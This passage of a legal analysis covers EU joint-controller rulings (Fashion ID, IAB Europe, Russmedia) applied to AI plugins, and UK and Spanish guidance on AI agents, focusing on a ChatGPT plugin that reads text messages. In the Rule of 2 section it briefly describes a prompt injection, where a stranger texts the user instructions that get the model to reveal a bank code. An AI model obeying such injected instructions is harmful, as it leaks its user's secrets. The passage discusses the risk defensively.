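5RB's *Fashion ID GmbH & Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* explains that the shop had "decisive influence" over the transmission because no data could have been sent had the shop not installed the button. Both companies also benefited, Facebook by receiving data and the shop by gaining publicity when visitors liked its products. They didn't need to have the same purpose to share responsibility.

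The court divided the duties in the same way. The shop had to tell visitors about the collection and transmission of their data and, where the law required consent, obtain it, because opening the shop's page triggered the transfer. Wiggin, a law firm, notes that the shop needed consent only for those operations. If the companies relied on a "legitimate interest" instead of consent, each had to have its own.

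This is fair to a shop that can't inspect Facebook's systems, but it gives the visitor only a partial remedy against the shop. She may care more about the profile Facebook builds with her IP address than about the address reaching Facebook, and she has to pursue Facebook over the profile.

### IAB Europe: writing the rules without seeing the data

IAB Europe runs a framework that websites use to record visitors' choices about advertising. When a visitor accepts or refuses tracking in a pop-up, software turns her choices into a code called a TC String, which advertising companies read to learn what she has allowed. IAB Europe wrote the rules for creating and sharing these codes but had no direct access to the data its members processed.

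According to IAB Europe, Belgium's data-protection authority found the association jointly responsible in 2022 both for the codes containing users' preferences and for what companies later did based on those preferences. The authority also fined IAB Europe €250,000.

The Court of Justice largely agreed about the codes in its 2024 judgment, subject to checks by the Belgian courts. A TC String can be personal data because companies can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. IAB Europe influenced the processing for its own purposes, since the framework helped its members buy and sell advertising and IAB Europe could suspend members that broke the rules. Its lack of access to the data did not exempt it from responsibility.

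But joint control "does not extend automatically" to later processing by websites and apps, according to the official summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024). The law firm Freshfields notes that the Court of Justice left national courts to confirm that IAB Europe had no part in that processing. In May 2025, a Brussels court held IAB Europe jointly responsible for the codes but not for the advertising auctions that followed, and left the fine in place.

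In the other 2024 ruling, which the CNIL cites about app stores, the Court of Justice found that imposing contract terms was not enough for joint control. IAB Europe went further by specifying how companies had to record and pass on a particular kind of personal data. OpenAI does something similar when it documents the location and IDs sent with each plugin call. An open protocol such as MCP is a weaker parallel, because anyone can run an MCP server without joining an association that could suspend them.

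### Russmedia: a false advertisement

On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it and kept it online.

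The woman sued. According to the court's press release, *Data protection* (2025), a first court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court ruled for Russmedia on the ground that it had only hosted the advertisement. The Court of Appeal in Cluj, a higher court, then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required of the marketplace and whether the EU's exemption for hosting services protected it.

The court's Advocate General largely sided with the marketplace in a non-binding opinion, given before the judges decided. He considered the marketplace only a processor of the personal data in advertisements and said it didn't have to check the advertisements systematically before publication (Euronews, 2025). The judges disagreed with him in their ruling of 2 December 2025.

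The judges accepted that the advertiser had mainly decided why and how to use the woman's data. But they found that Russmedia was a controller too, because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Their main evidence was the marketplace's terms, in which Russmedia reserved the right to copy, distribute, modify and translate the content, pass it to partners, and delete it without giving a reason.

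Russmedia also helped decide how the data reached the public. According to the Danish text of the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment, *Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press* (2025), a marketplace does this when it sets an advertisement's audience, layout or duration, or the headings it appears under. By accepting anonymous advertisements, Russmedia had made it easier to publish someone's data without their consent. It couldn't escape responsibility by arguing that it hadn't written the advertisement.

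The judges gave a lot of weight to broad rights over users' content that Russmedia reserved in its terms but may never have used in this case. The Romanian court hadn't established whether Russmedia passed the advertisement to the other websites or they copied it without permission. Many online services reserve similar rights, often as standard wording, so a company might try to avoid joint control by deleting them from its terms.

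That probably wouldn't be enough for a marketplace that still organised and promoted the advertisements for profit. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) describes it as unclear how many of the court's factors a platform must meet, though the judges seem to list them as alternatives.

### Checks before publication

A marketplace in Russmedia's position must do three things before it publishes an advertisement:

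1. Identify whether the advertisement contains sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sex life.
2. If it does, check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes.
3. If not, refuse to publish it unless the advertiser shows that this person has explicitly consented or that another exception in the GDPR applies.

The duty applies if the marketplace knows, or ought to know, that users are likely to post such advertisements, and it begins when the company designs its service. The judges stressed that anyone can copy sensitive data once it is online, and that the person concerned may never get it erased, so removing the advertisement within an hour wasn't enough.

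In Russmedia, the Court of Justice gave two reasons for requiring the marketplace to identify the advertiser. First, a person who posts her own sensitive data may be giving explicit consent by doing so, but a stranger can't consent for her. Second, joint controllers must agree on who does what, which is impossible if one doesn't know who the other is.

The definition of sensitive data covers false claims, such as the one about the woman in this case, and information that reveals something sensitive only by inference. By that reasoning, a restaurant request for "no raw fish and no wine for one guest" might count as health data even if it doesn't mention pregnancy.

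Russmedia also had to take appropriate measures to stop other websites from copying sensitive advertisements. This isn't strict liability, because copies alone don't prove that a marketplace's security was inadequate, and the company must be allowed to show that its security was appropriate.

Russmedia couldn't use the hosting exemption to avoid any of these duties. The exemption came from the EU's e-commerce directive, which did not cover data protection. According to the court's *Monthly Case-Law Digest* (2026), a company with GDPR duties may still use the exemption for other matters. A marketplace could therefore be protected against a defamation claim but not against a data-protection claim over the same advertisement.

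EU law also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users post. The judges said that complying with the GDPR isn't general monitoring, but Woods notes that they didn't explain why. This is a weakness in the judgment, because a marketplace may have to scan every advertisement to find the few with sensitive data.

### Does Russmedia remake platform liability?

Many lawyers think the judgment changes the law for platforms in general. Fritz and Pfleger (2025), in *CJEU in Russmedia Digital*, expect its effects to reach "far beyond the facts of the case at hand". The law firm Reed Smith sees a potential shift from responding to complaints to preventing violations before publication. A good argument for this reading is that social networks and video sites also organise users' posts, earn advertising revenue from them and reserve broad rights to reuse them.

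Other commentators emphasise the unusual facts of *Russmedia*. The law firm Orrick, in *Are Operators of Online Marketplaces Responsible for User Content Under the GDPR?* (2025), calls the case "fairly specific" and expects that some marketplaces will not be joint controllers. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), links the finding of joint control to the platform's use of personal data for its own commercial purposes. The case also combined an anonymous advertiser, highly sensitive data and publication to the whole internet, and few disputes involve all three.

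Each reading seems right about a different part of the judgment. The test for who counts as a controller comes from earlier cases, including Wirtschaftsakademie and Fashion ID, and is not specific to marketplaces. The duty to check identities depends much more on the facts, because the GDPR requires measures that suit the particular risk. A platform could therefore be a joint controller under Russmedia without having to check every user's identity.

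Writing in *EU* in February, Cisse and O'Connell (2026) found little in the judgment to suggest that its reasoning excludes ordinary posts on any platform, and predicted that the question would soon return to the Court of Justice. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no later ruling from that court, EU legislation or official guidance that settles it, and no reported final decision from Cluj. Most of the published response has come from lawyers and academics.

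EU legislation changed while the case was under way. The hosting exemption is now in the Digital Services Act, and that Act applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR instead of excluding data protection from its scope. Woods thinks it is unclear whether the new wording would change the result. UK courts may take Russmedia into account but don't have to follow it. An older case in Northern Ireland suggested that the hosting exemption could apply to data-protection claims.

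### Applying the tests to an AI plugin

None of the four judgments concerns an AI plugin. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether an AI platform and a plugin's developer are joint controllers. Applying the judgments' tests to plugins therefore means reasoning by analogy.

In the birthday dinner example, suppose ChatGPT fills in the special-requests field with "quiet table, one guest is pregnant, no raw fish" and sends it to the booking company. The table covers only that operation, not what the booking company does later.

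| Fact | Effect on the case for joint control of sending | Closest judgment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI designed the interface and decided which extra data to attach | Strengthens it | IAB Europe, Russmedia |
| ChatGPT chose the plugin and wrote the text | Strengthens it considerably | Fashion ID |
| The booking company defined the field and invited free text | Strengthens it | Fashion ID, where Facebook supplied the button |
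| OpenAI may reuse the plugin's answers in Memory or for training | Strengthens it, as evidence that OpenAI has purposes of its own | Russmedia |
| The user asked for a table | Weakens it somewhat | Russmedia, where the advertiser chose the content |
| OpenAI runs an assistant and the booking company takes reservations | Weakens it slightly | Fashion ID |
| OpenAI can't access the booking company's servers | Barely affects it | IAB Europe |

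OpenAI's best argument is probably that it acted on the user's instruction, especially if it never used the exchange for its own purposes. But in Russmedia, the advertiser wrote the whole advertisement, and the court still held that the marketplace was a controller. The user didn't write the note about the pregnancy, so her instruction accounts for less of the processing than the advertiser's did.

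The companies' separate purposes are a weaker defence. Fashion ID wanted publicity and Facebook wanted data, yet sending the data served both. Similarly, a completed booking gives OpenAI a more useful product and the booking company a customer. In Russmedia, the court repeated that even separate decisions can create joint control if they complement each other and noticeably affect why and how the data is processed. The developer's decision to offer a free-text field and OpenAI's decision to let a model fill it seem to fit that description.

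So there is a fairly strong case that the two companies jointly control the sending of the note, even though OpenAI's contract describes them as independent. The case for joint control over the booking company's later uses is much weaker. If the company uses the note to advertise prams, Fashion ID and IAB Europe suggest that it alone is responsible, unless OpenAI also helped decide on that use. OpenAI's lack of access to the company's servers barely matters for the sending, but it helps to show that OpenAI had no influence over later uses.

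A court could instead find that OpenAI alone controls the sending. In Russmedia, the judges said that a marketplace that passes data to other websites under distribution agreements is in principle the only controller of that disclosure. OpenAI likewise sends data to developers who have accepted its terms. But a plugin developer specifies the fields it wants filled, which makes it more like Facebook with its Like button than a website that receives an advertisement. OpenAI would be responsible for sending the note in either case.

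The result could also vary with the design of the plugin:

- With a custom connector in Claude, Anthropic has less influence over who receives the data, because the user adds the server herself. But Claude still decides when to call the connector and what to write.
- With OpenAI's Reserve button, the diner can write the details herself, so OpenAI has little influence over the words. It might still share responsibility for the transfer, because Fashion ID was a joint controller even though visitors' browsers sent the data straight to Facebook.

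Even if OpenAI is a joint controller, it wouldn't necessarily have all the duties that Russmedia had. ChatGPT sends the note to one company instead of publishing it, which greatly reduces the risk of uncontrolled copying. Checking the user's identity would achieve little, because it would confirm who she was but not whether her sister had agreed.

The duty to look for sensitive data is easier to apply here. OpenAI ought to know that people mention other people's health when they plan meals. It might be appropriate for OpenAI to detect health information before sending it, then either leave it out or ask the user whether the restaurant needs it. The user's approval wouldn't replace her sister's explicit consent, but asking would prevent many unnecessary disclosures.

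Refusing to send such information might mean that a diner could not warn a restaurant about a friend's serious nut allergy without first documenting the friend's consent. Regulators could reduce this problem by explaining how a platform may accept evidence of consent in ordinary situations. A request such as "no nuts in any dish" would often work without describing anyone's health.

### What joint control would give a user

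Article 26 of the GDPR would require OpenAI and the booking company to divide their duties by agreement, but the user and her sister could each exercise their rights against either company regardless of that agreement. For example, the sister could ask OpenAI for access to the data about her that the companies jointly processed, and OpenAI couldn't refuse just because the agreement made the booking company responsible for access requests. She would still have to ask the booking company for data that only it controlled, such as a later advertising profile.

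Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage, including distress and other non-financial harm, caused by a breach of the regulation. If several companies are involved in the same processing and are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

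Suppose a court finds both companies responsible for unlawfully sending the pregnancy note and sets the sister's compensation at €1,000. She can collect the full amount from OpenAI, even if the booking company has no money. If the court considers OpenAI 70% responsible, OpenAI can claim €300 from the booking company. It might also try to recover the remaining €700 under the developer's indemnity, but that dispute wouldn't reduce what the sister receives.

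This rule covers joint controllers as well as separate controllers and processors involved in the same processing. Joint control would still help the sister, because either company would find it harder to argue that the sending was entirely the other's responsibility.

She would have to prove that someone broke the law, that she suffered damage, and that the violation caused it. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that a violation alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation, but that the harm needn't meet a minimum level of seriousness. The companies could argue that the note mentioned only "one guest", so it wasn't about an identifiable person. That argument would be weaker if the booking listed the guests' names or restaurant staff could tell whom the note meant.

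Causation could be harder to prove. If a waiter told the parents about the pregnancy, OpenAI would argue that the waiter caused the harm. The sister could answer that the waiter knew only because ChatGPT had sent the note, and a court would have to decide whether that link was close enough.

The compensation might also be small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for people who had only lost control of data that outsiders collected from Facebook. The first court to hear the Russmedia case in Romania awarded the woman €7,000, but her claim also covered harm to her reputation and the use of her photographs. For many plugin users, a lawsuit over one message would cost more than they could recover, unless a consumer organisation brought claims for a large group.

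## The Apple Messages plugin under UK and Spanish guidance on AI agents

In the birthday dinner example, the user typed her sister's news into ChatGPT herself. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search and summarise a user's text messages, and draft and send replies. If the sister had announced her pregnancy by text, ChatGPT could now find the news when the user asks it to "look through my family's messages for anything the restaurant should know".

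The plugin works with iMessage, SMS and RCS, the standard replacing SMS, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026). OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to find birthdays in messages and add them to a calendar. The plugin runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in an agent called ChatGPT Work, but Thurrott reports that it doesn't work in ordinary chats.

### OpenAI as the outside developer

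OpenAI built this plugin, so here the AI company is the outside developer and depends on Apple's system. Apple's macOS controls which programs can access the messages, much as ChatGPT controls what a booking company receives. It is unclear whether Apple helped with the plugin. Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages* notes that Apple kept disabling Beeper Mini, an app that gave Android users access to iMessage, so Apple may not have to accept this plugin either.

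OpenAI also runs the platform where the plugin appears. Its Service Terms disclaim responsibility for data an app has received, unless OpenAI owns the app. OpenAI owns this one, so it can't refer a worried user to another company's privacy policy.

To set up the plugin, the user must let ChatGPT read the message history on her Mac, see her contacts' names and use automation tools. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) lists three macOS permissions: AppleScript, which lets one program give commands to another; Accessibility, which lets a program operate the controls on the screen; and Full Disk Access, which lets a program read files that macOS normally protects, including other apps' data, and so covers far more than messages. If Apple offers no narrower permission for reading messages, it shares responsibility for this broad access.

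### What stays on the Mac

OpenAI told journalists that the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when a request specifically calls for them, and doesn't automatically upload or index the message history. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* also reports OpenAI's statement that it stores message content on the user's computer and doesn't save it to its servers. Users can choose to save conversation data to the cloud.

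Thurrott makes the stronger claim that ChatGPT doesn't send private messages to OpenAI's servers at all. That is hard to reconcile with how ChatGPT usually works, because its models run in data centres. Unless OpenAI has put a capable model on the Mac itself, summarising a family chat means sending the relevant texts to OpenAI, at least briefly, even if they aren't saved. This matters legally because the GDPR covers using and transmitting personal data as well as storing it.

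Sending a message is a separate step, and by default the user approves each message and its recipients. She can also choose "Always allow sending to this chat", but iClarified (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this removes the final review before a message goes out in her name. She can later withdraw this approval in ChatGPT's settings, but that won't recall messages ChatGPT has already sent.

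### The people who never agreed

Only the person who installs the plugin has to approve it. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told Sataua that everyone he texted would "never know that I have a third party inside that application". He compares the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of Lookout, a mobile security company, thinks that word is "a little too strong", because spyware takes data without permission and this feature is off until the user turns it on. But he agrees the risk is significant.

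Neither of them claims that OpenAI has broken Apple's encryption. End-to-end encryption protects a message while it travels between devices, but the plugin reads it after it arrives. A sender who relied on encryption to keep companies out of a conversation can therefore lose that protection if the recipient uses the plugin.

Recipients can already screenshot a text, forward it or paste it into ChatGPT, and few people would say that a friend needs permission to reread old messages, so the plugin arguably doesn't create a wholly new power. It does change how messages are selected. Someone who pastes a text has read it and decided to share it, but when a user asks ChatGPT to search five years of messages, the model selects which ones to open, and the user may learn which they were only from the answer. The arrangement resembles Facebook's old interface, through which quiz takers gave an app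 their friends' data, although OpenAI says it doesn't copy the history in bulk.

### The UK report

The ICO, the UK regulator, published a report on AI agents in January 2026, seven months before the plugin came out. The ICO uses "agent" to mean, roughly, an AI system that can plan and act with some independence, using outside tools. The ICO's *Introduction* states that reports in the series are "not guidance or formal regulatory expectations", so a company can't breach this one, though the law it discusses is binding.

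In its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO rejects the idea that an organisation can blame the agent, which is not a legal entity. Developers and deployers may not fully control what an agent does, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. So if ChatGPT opens a message that nobody expected it to open, the organisation that chose to use it that way cannot use the unpredictability as an excuse.

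The ICO is less definite about which organisation that is. It lists "determining controller and processor responsibilities" along the supply chain among the new risks of agents, and says it will be essential to identify at least one controller. It doesn't give a rule for deciding whether an outside service an agent calls is a controller or a processor.

The ICO tends to place responsibility on suppliers when the public uses agents. Most people won't build their own agents, and the ICO doubts that they could apply or maintain the necessary safeguards without help. It concludes that suppliers should have good governance before they sell an agent and should make sure it suits its users. Asking users to approve permissions during setup would therefore be a weak defence for OpenAI, because a user can refuse to give the Messages plugin Full Disk Access but can't redesign it to need less access.

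The ICO expects organisations to be able to trace how an agent uses personal data, and to work out their transparency duties before they start. It warns of "invisible processing", in which people can't exercise their rights because they don't know that anyone is using their data. It also says organisations shouldn't give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. A plugin that can read a whole message history to answer one question about Friday's dinner fits that principle only if something limits each search.

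The ICO's report already covers this kind of product, describing personal assistants that need access to a user's communications and calendar, may hold information about people the user deals with, and could undermine encryption.

### The Spanish guidance

Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, published its guidance on 18 February 2026, according to Iglesias in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*. The 71-page guidance is much more specific about roles than the UK report. It is for organisations and doesn't cover agents that people use at home, though the AEPD notes that those may also raise legal questions.

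In AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the regulator suggests starting with the same task done without an agent. If an employee phones a car rental agency for a colleague's bill, the employer and the agency are separate controllers, and they remain so if an agent asks for the bill instead. The organisation then has to add whatever extra processing the agent's own components bring in. The AEPD works through several situations, which would apply to the Messages plugin roughly as follows:

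| What the agent does | Outside company's role, according to the AEPD | Example with the Messages plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up facts without revealing or linking to anyone | None under data-protection law | ChatGPT checks a restaurant's opening hours |
| Sends personal data to a service that works on it for the organisation | Processor | A language model summarises a client's texts |
| Exchanges personal data with a company that has its own use for it | Usually a separate controller | ChatGPT gives a client's name to a booking company |
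| Runs entirely on the organisation's own equipment | There is no outside company to classify | A search that never leaves the Mac |

The comparison works well for the restaurant booking, which people have made by phone for decades, but less well for the message search. Before the plugin, an employee who wanted to know what a client had said in March scrolled back and read it, without involving an outside company. The agent does involve one, and the extra processing this adds is most of what needs analysing.

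The AEPD says that an agent running entirely locally, as in the last row of the table, needs no further analysis of who is responsible. OpenAI's wording is "locally by default", which leaves room for exceptions, and a single summary produced on OpenAI's servers would move the plugin into the second row.

The AEPD also requires the controller to design and document the data flows, naming the third parties behind each system and their roles. If someone asks the agent to find clients' birthdays and put them in a calendar, the documentation would have to cover the message history on the Mac, the ChatGPT app, OpenAI's servers if the text goes there, and the company that hosts the calendar. If the agent adds recipients that people weren't told about, the controller must tell both the people the data is about and the staff who use the agent.

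A controller that picks an agent as a means of doing its work remains responsible for the steps the agent chooses. The AEPD attributes an agent's access to personal data to human choices about its design, configuration and prompts. It lists shifting all responsibility onto the user or a human supervisor as a threat that organisations should guard against.

#### The Rule of 2 and standing approval

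The most practical test in the Spanish guidance comes from browser security. Under the "Rule of 2", an agent should never combine all three of these abilities without a safeguard:

- taking in material from outside that nobody has checked;
- reaching sensitive information;
- acting automatically.

The AEPD's example of a forbidden combination is an agent that answers email by itself while it has free access to sensitive files. The Messages plugin comes close to this. Anyone who knows the user's number can text her instructions aimed at the model, such as a request to repeat the last code from her bank, and her message history is sensitive. Only the agent's ability to answer by itself depends on her settings.

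She can see the bank code in the draft and stop it if she approves each message, but not if she has chosen "Always allow" for that chat. OpenAI's design limits the damage, because the standing approval covers one conversation and ChatGPT reads messages only on request. A stranger would need to be in an approved chat, perhaps a large group, and wait for the user to ask ChatGPT to deal with that chat. The risk is narrower than in the email example, but under the AEPD's rule, "Always allow" still looks like a setting that an organisation shouldn't let its staff use. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for security, and meeting it wouldn't make a search lawful.

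### A daughter searching family messages

Suppose the user asks ChatGPT on her personal account to search the family's messages for foods the guests avoid. ChatGPT finds the sister's text about avoiding raw fish and the reason for it.

The GDPR doesn't apply to the user here because Article 2 excludes processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The law's preamble gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. The UK's version of the law has the same exemption.

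The word "purely" limits the exemption. In 2003, the EU's Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish woman who had put information about fellow church volunteers on a public website, and in 2014 to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A private search of family texts should qualify because it involves neither publication nor surveillance of a public place. The exemption wouldn't cover a user who searched the same messages to find customers for her catering business.

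Under the same recital, the exemption doesn't extend to OpenAI, which only supplies the means for the user's personal activity. OpenAI can therefore have many duties under the GDPR for a search even when the user has none.

OpenAI's duties depend on what it processes. If the search stayed on the Mac, OpenAI would mostly be a software maker, and supplying software isn't in itself processing personal data. Once text reaches its servers, OpenAI is probably a controller. The Spanish guidance treats a company that supplies an agent as a processor, on the assumption that an organisation has hired the company for a task and is answerable for the result. A private user isn't in that organisation's position, and OpenAI decided what the plugin can fetch and what happens to the text afterwards.

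That leaves OpenAI with a problem over the sister's pregnancy, because she hasn't consented to its use of her health information and the user can't consent for her. A ban on the plugin for this reason seems unlikely, since email providers have handled other people's medical news for decades without regulators trying to stop them. But an email provider mostly stores and delivers messages, whereas ChatGPT reads them to draw conclusions. The ICO asks organisations to consider whether their agents might infer or use sensitive information when the task doesn't obviously call for it.

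### An employee searching clients' messages

If an estate agent uses the plugin at work to find what a client said about her divorce and budget, the household exemption doesn't apply. The estate agency decides why it uses clients' data, so it is the controller, and the employee acts on its behalf. If the agency has a business account, OpenAI's contract makes OpenAI its processor.

| | Family messages, personal account | Clients' messages, business account |
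|---|---|---|
| Person who searches | Exempt | Acts for her employer |
| Employer | Not involved | Controller |
| OpenAI | Probably a controller for what reaches its servers | Processor, unless it uses the data for its own purposes |
| Who must inform the other people | OpenAI, in principle | The employer |
| Whom they can ask for their data | OpenAI | The employer, with OpenAI's help |

The firm would need a legal basis for the search, an updated record of its processing, and a privacy notice that tells clients about the new recipient. It should also keep the search narrow. The AEPD suggests that a company checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. The equivalent here would be to search only the thread with one client. That limit is hard to guarantee with a permission as broad as Full Disk Access,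 and an employee's Mac may also hold texts from her family, which her employer has no reason to process.

The plugin poses greater privacy risks for some professions. In *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, the law firm Holland & Hart raises it as an issue for texts between lawyers and clients, whose relationship is based on confidentiality.

All of this assumes that the employer knows about the plugin. An employee might install it on her own Mac with her own ChatGPT account because clients text her personal number. The firm then has no contract with OpenAI covering the messages, and OpenAI may train its models on the chat if she has left that setting on. The firm's administrators can disable the plugin on company accounts, but not on hers. The ICO warns that employees who experiment with agents may quickly end up processing personal data in unplanned ways, which makes it difficult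 for a firm's data protection officer to monitor the processing.

The firm would probably still have to answer to the client. It let staff handle business by personal text message, and a client has no way to know which account the estate agent uses. A clear ban and some training would help the firm's defence. If the employee had searched the messages for her own purposes, a regulator might treat her as a controller too.

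### What the other correspondents can do

The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* says that people's rights apply wherever an AI system uses their personal data, so on paper the sister has the same rights against OpenAI as an account holder. A company that gets someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, though the GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

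OpenAI would probably rely on that exception. It may have no contact details for the sister beyond a phone number in a message, and writing to everyone who appears in a user's texts would mean collecting more data about them. Those notices would also reveal that the user had been searching. The person with the strongest reason to object is therefore unlikely to hear about the search.

If the sister does find out, perhaps because the user mentions it, a request to OpenAI may achieve little. If OpenAI didn't save the text, it can truthfully answer that it holds nothing. If the user saved the conversation to the cloud, her news is in another person's account, under a first name or "my sister". OpenAI would have to find it, confirm that the request came from her, and avoid disclosing the user's private chat in its reply.

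A client of the estate agent is better off than the sister, because she knows which firm to ask, and the firm must answer even though the data is on OpenAI's servers. The AEPD says that organisations must build agents' memory and logs so that they can respond to such requests, and that the prompts staff type could also fall within a justified request for access. The client might therefore learn that someone had searched for "divorce" in her messages. The sister can't demand this information from the user, because the exemption removes the user's data-protection duties. Other laws, such as those on breach of confidence, may still apply, but she is unlikely to sue a sibling over a search.

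Her most effective step is to ask her family not to use the plugin on her messages, though she can't check whether they comply. OpenAI or Apple could do more for her, for instance by letting senders mark messages as off limits to AI apps, although this couldn't stop anyone from copying the text by hand. Apple would be better placed to add such a mark because it runs both Messages and the permissions system.

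### What the two texts leave open

The clearest gap in the guidance is private use of the plugin, which could involve millions of people. The AEPD excludes home use, and the ICO discusses personal assistants at length but doesn't decide who the controller is when someone uses one on their own messages.

The AEPD's examples treat outside companies as either processors or separate controllers, but the European rulings on shared responsibility suggest that two companies can jointly control a single step, such as passing a client's details from ChatGPT to a booking company. Neither the AEPD's guidance nor the ICO's settles whether Apple has any role when its permission screen opens the message history to another company's agent, or how much an agent may read to find what it needs. The ICO reports that the people it consulted disagreed about the second question. Some wanted users to choose each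 source in advance, while others argued that agents work better with more context.

The ICO's plans for 2026, set out in *Next steps*, included public consultations on updated guidance about automated decisions and profiling, continued work on a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and a joint publication on agents expected from a forum of UK regulators. The consultation on automated decisions has since taken place, according to Wiggin, and the ICO aims in the coming year for the public to have appropriate choice and control over how AI systems use their data.

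That work will matter more to the estate agent's client than to the sister. The special rules on automated decisions apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a tenancy. Searching a family's texts for a dinner reservation doesn't involve that kind of decision about her.
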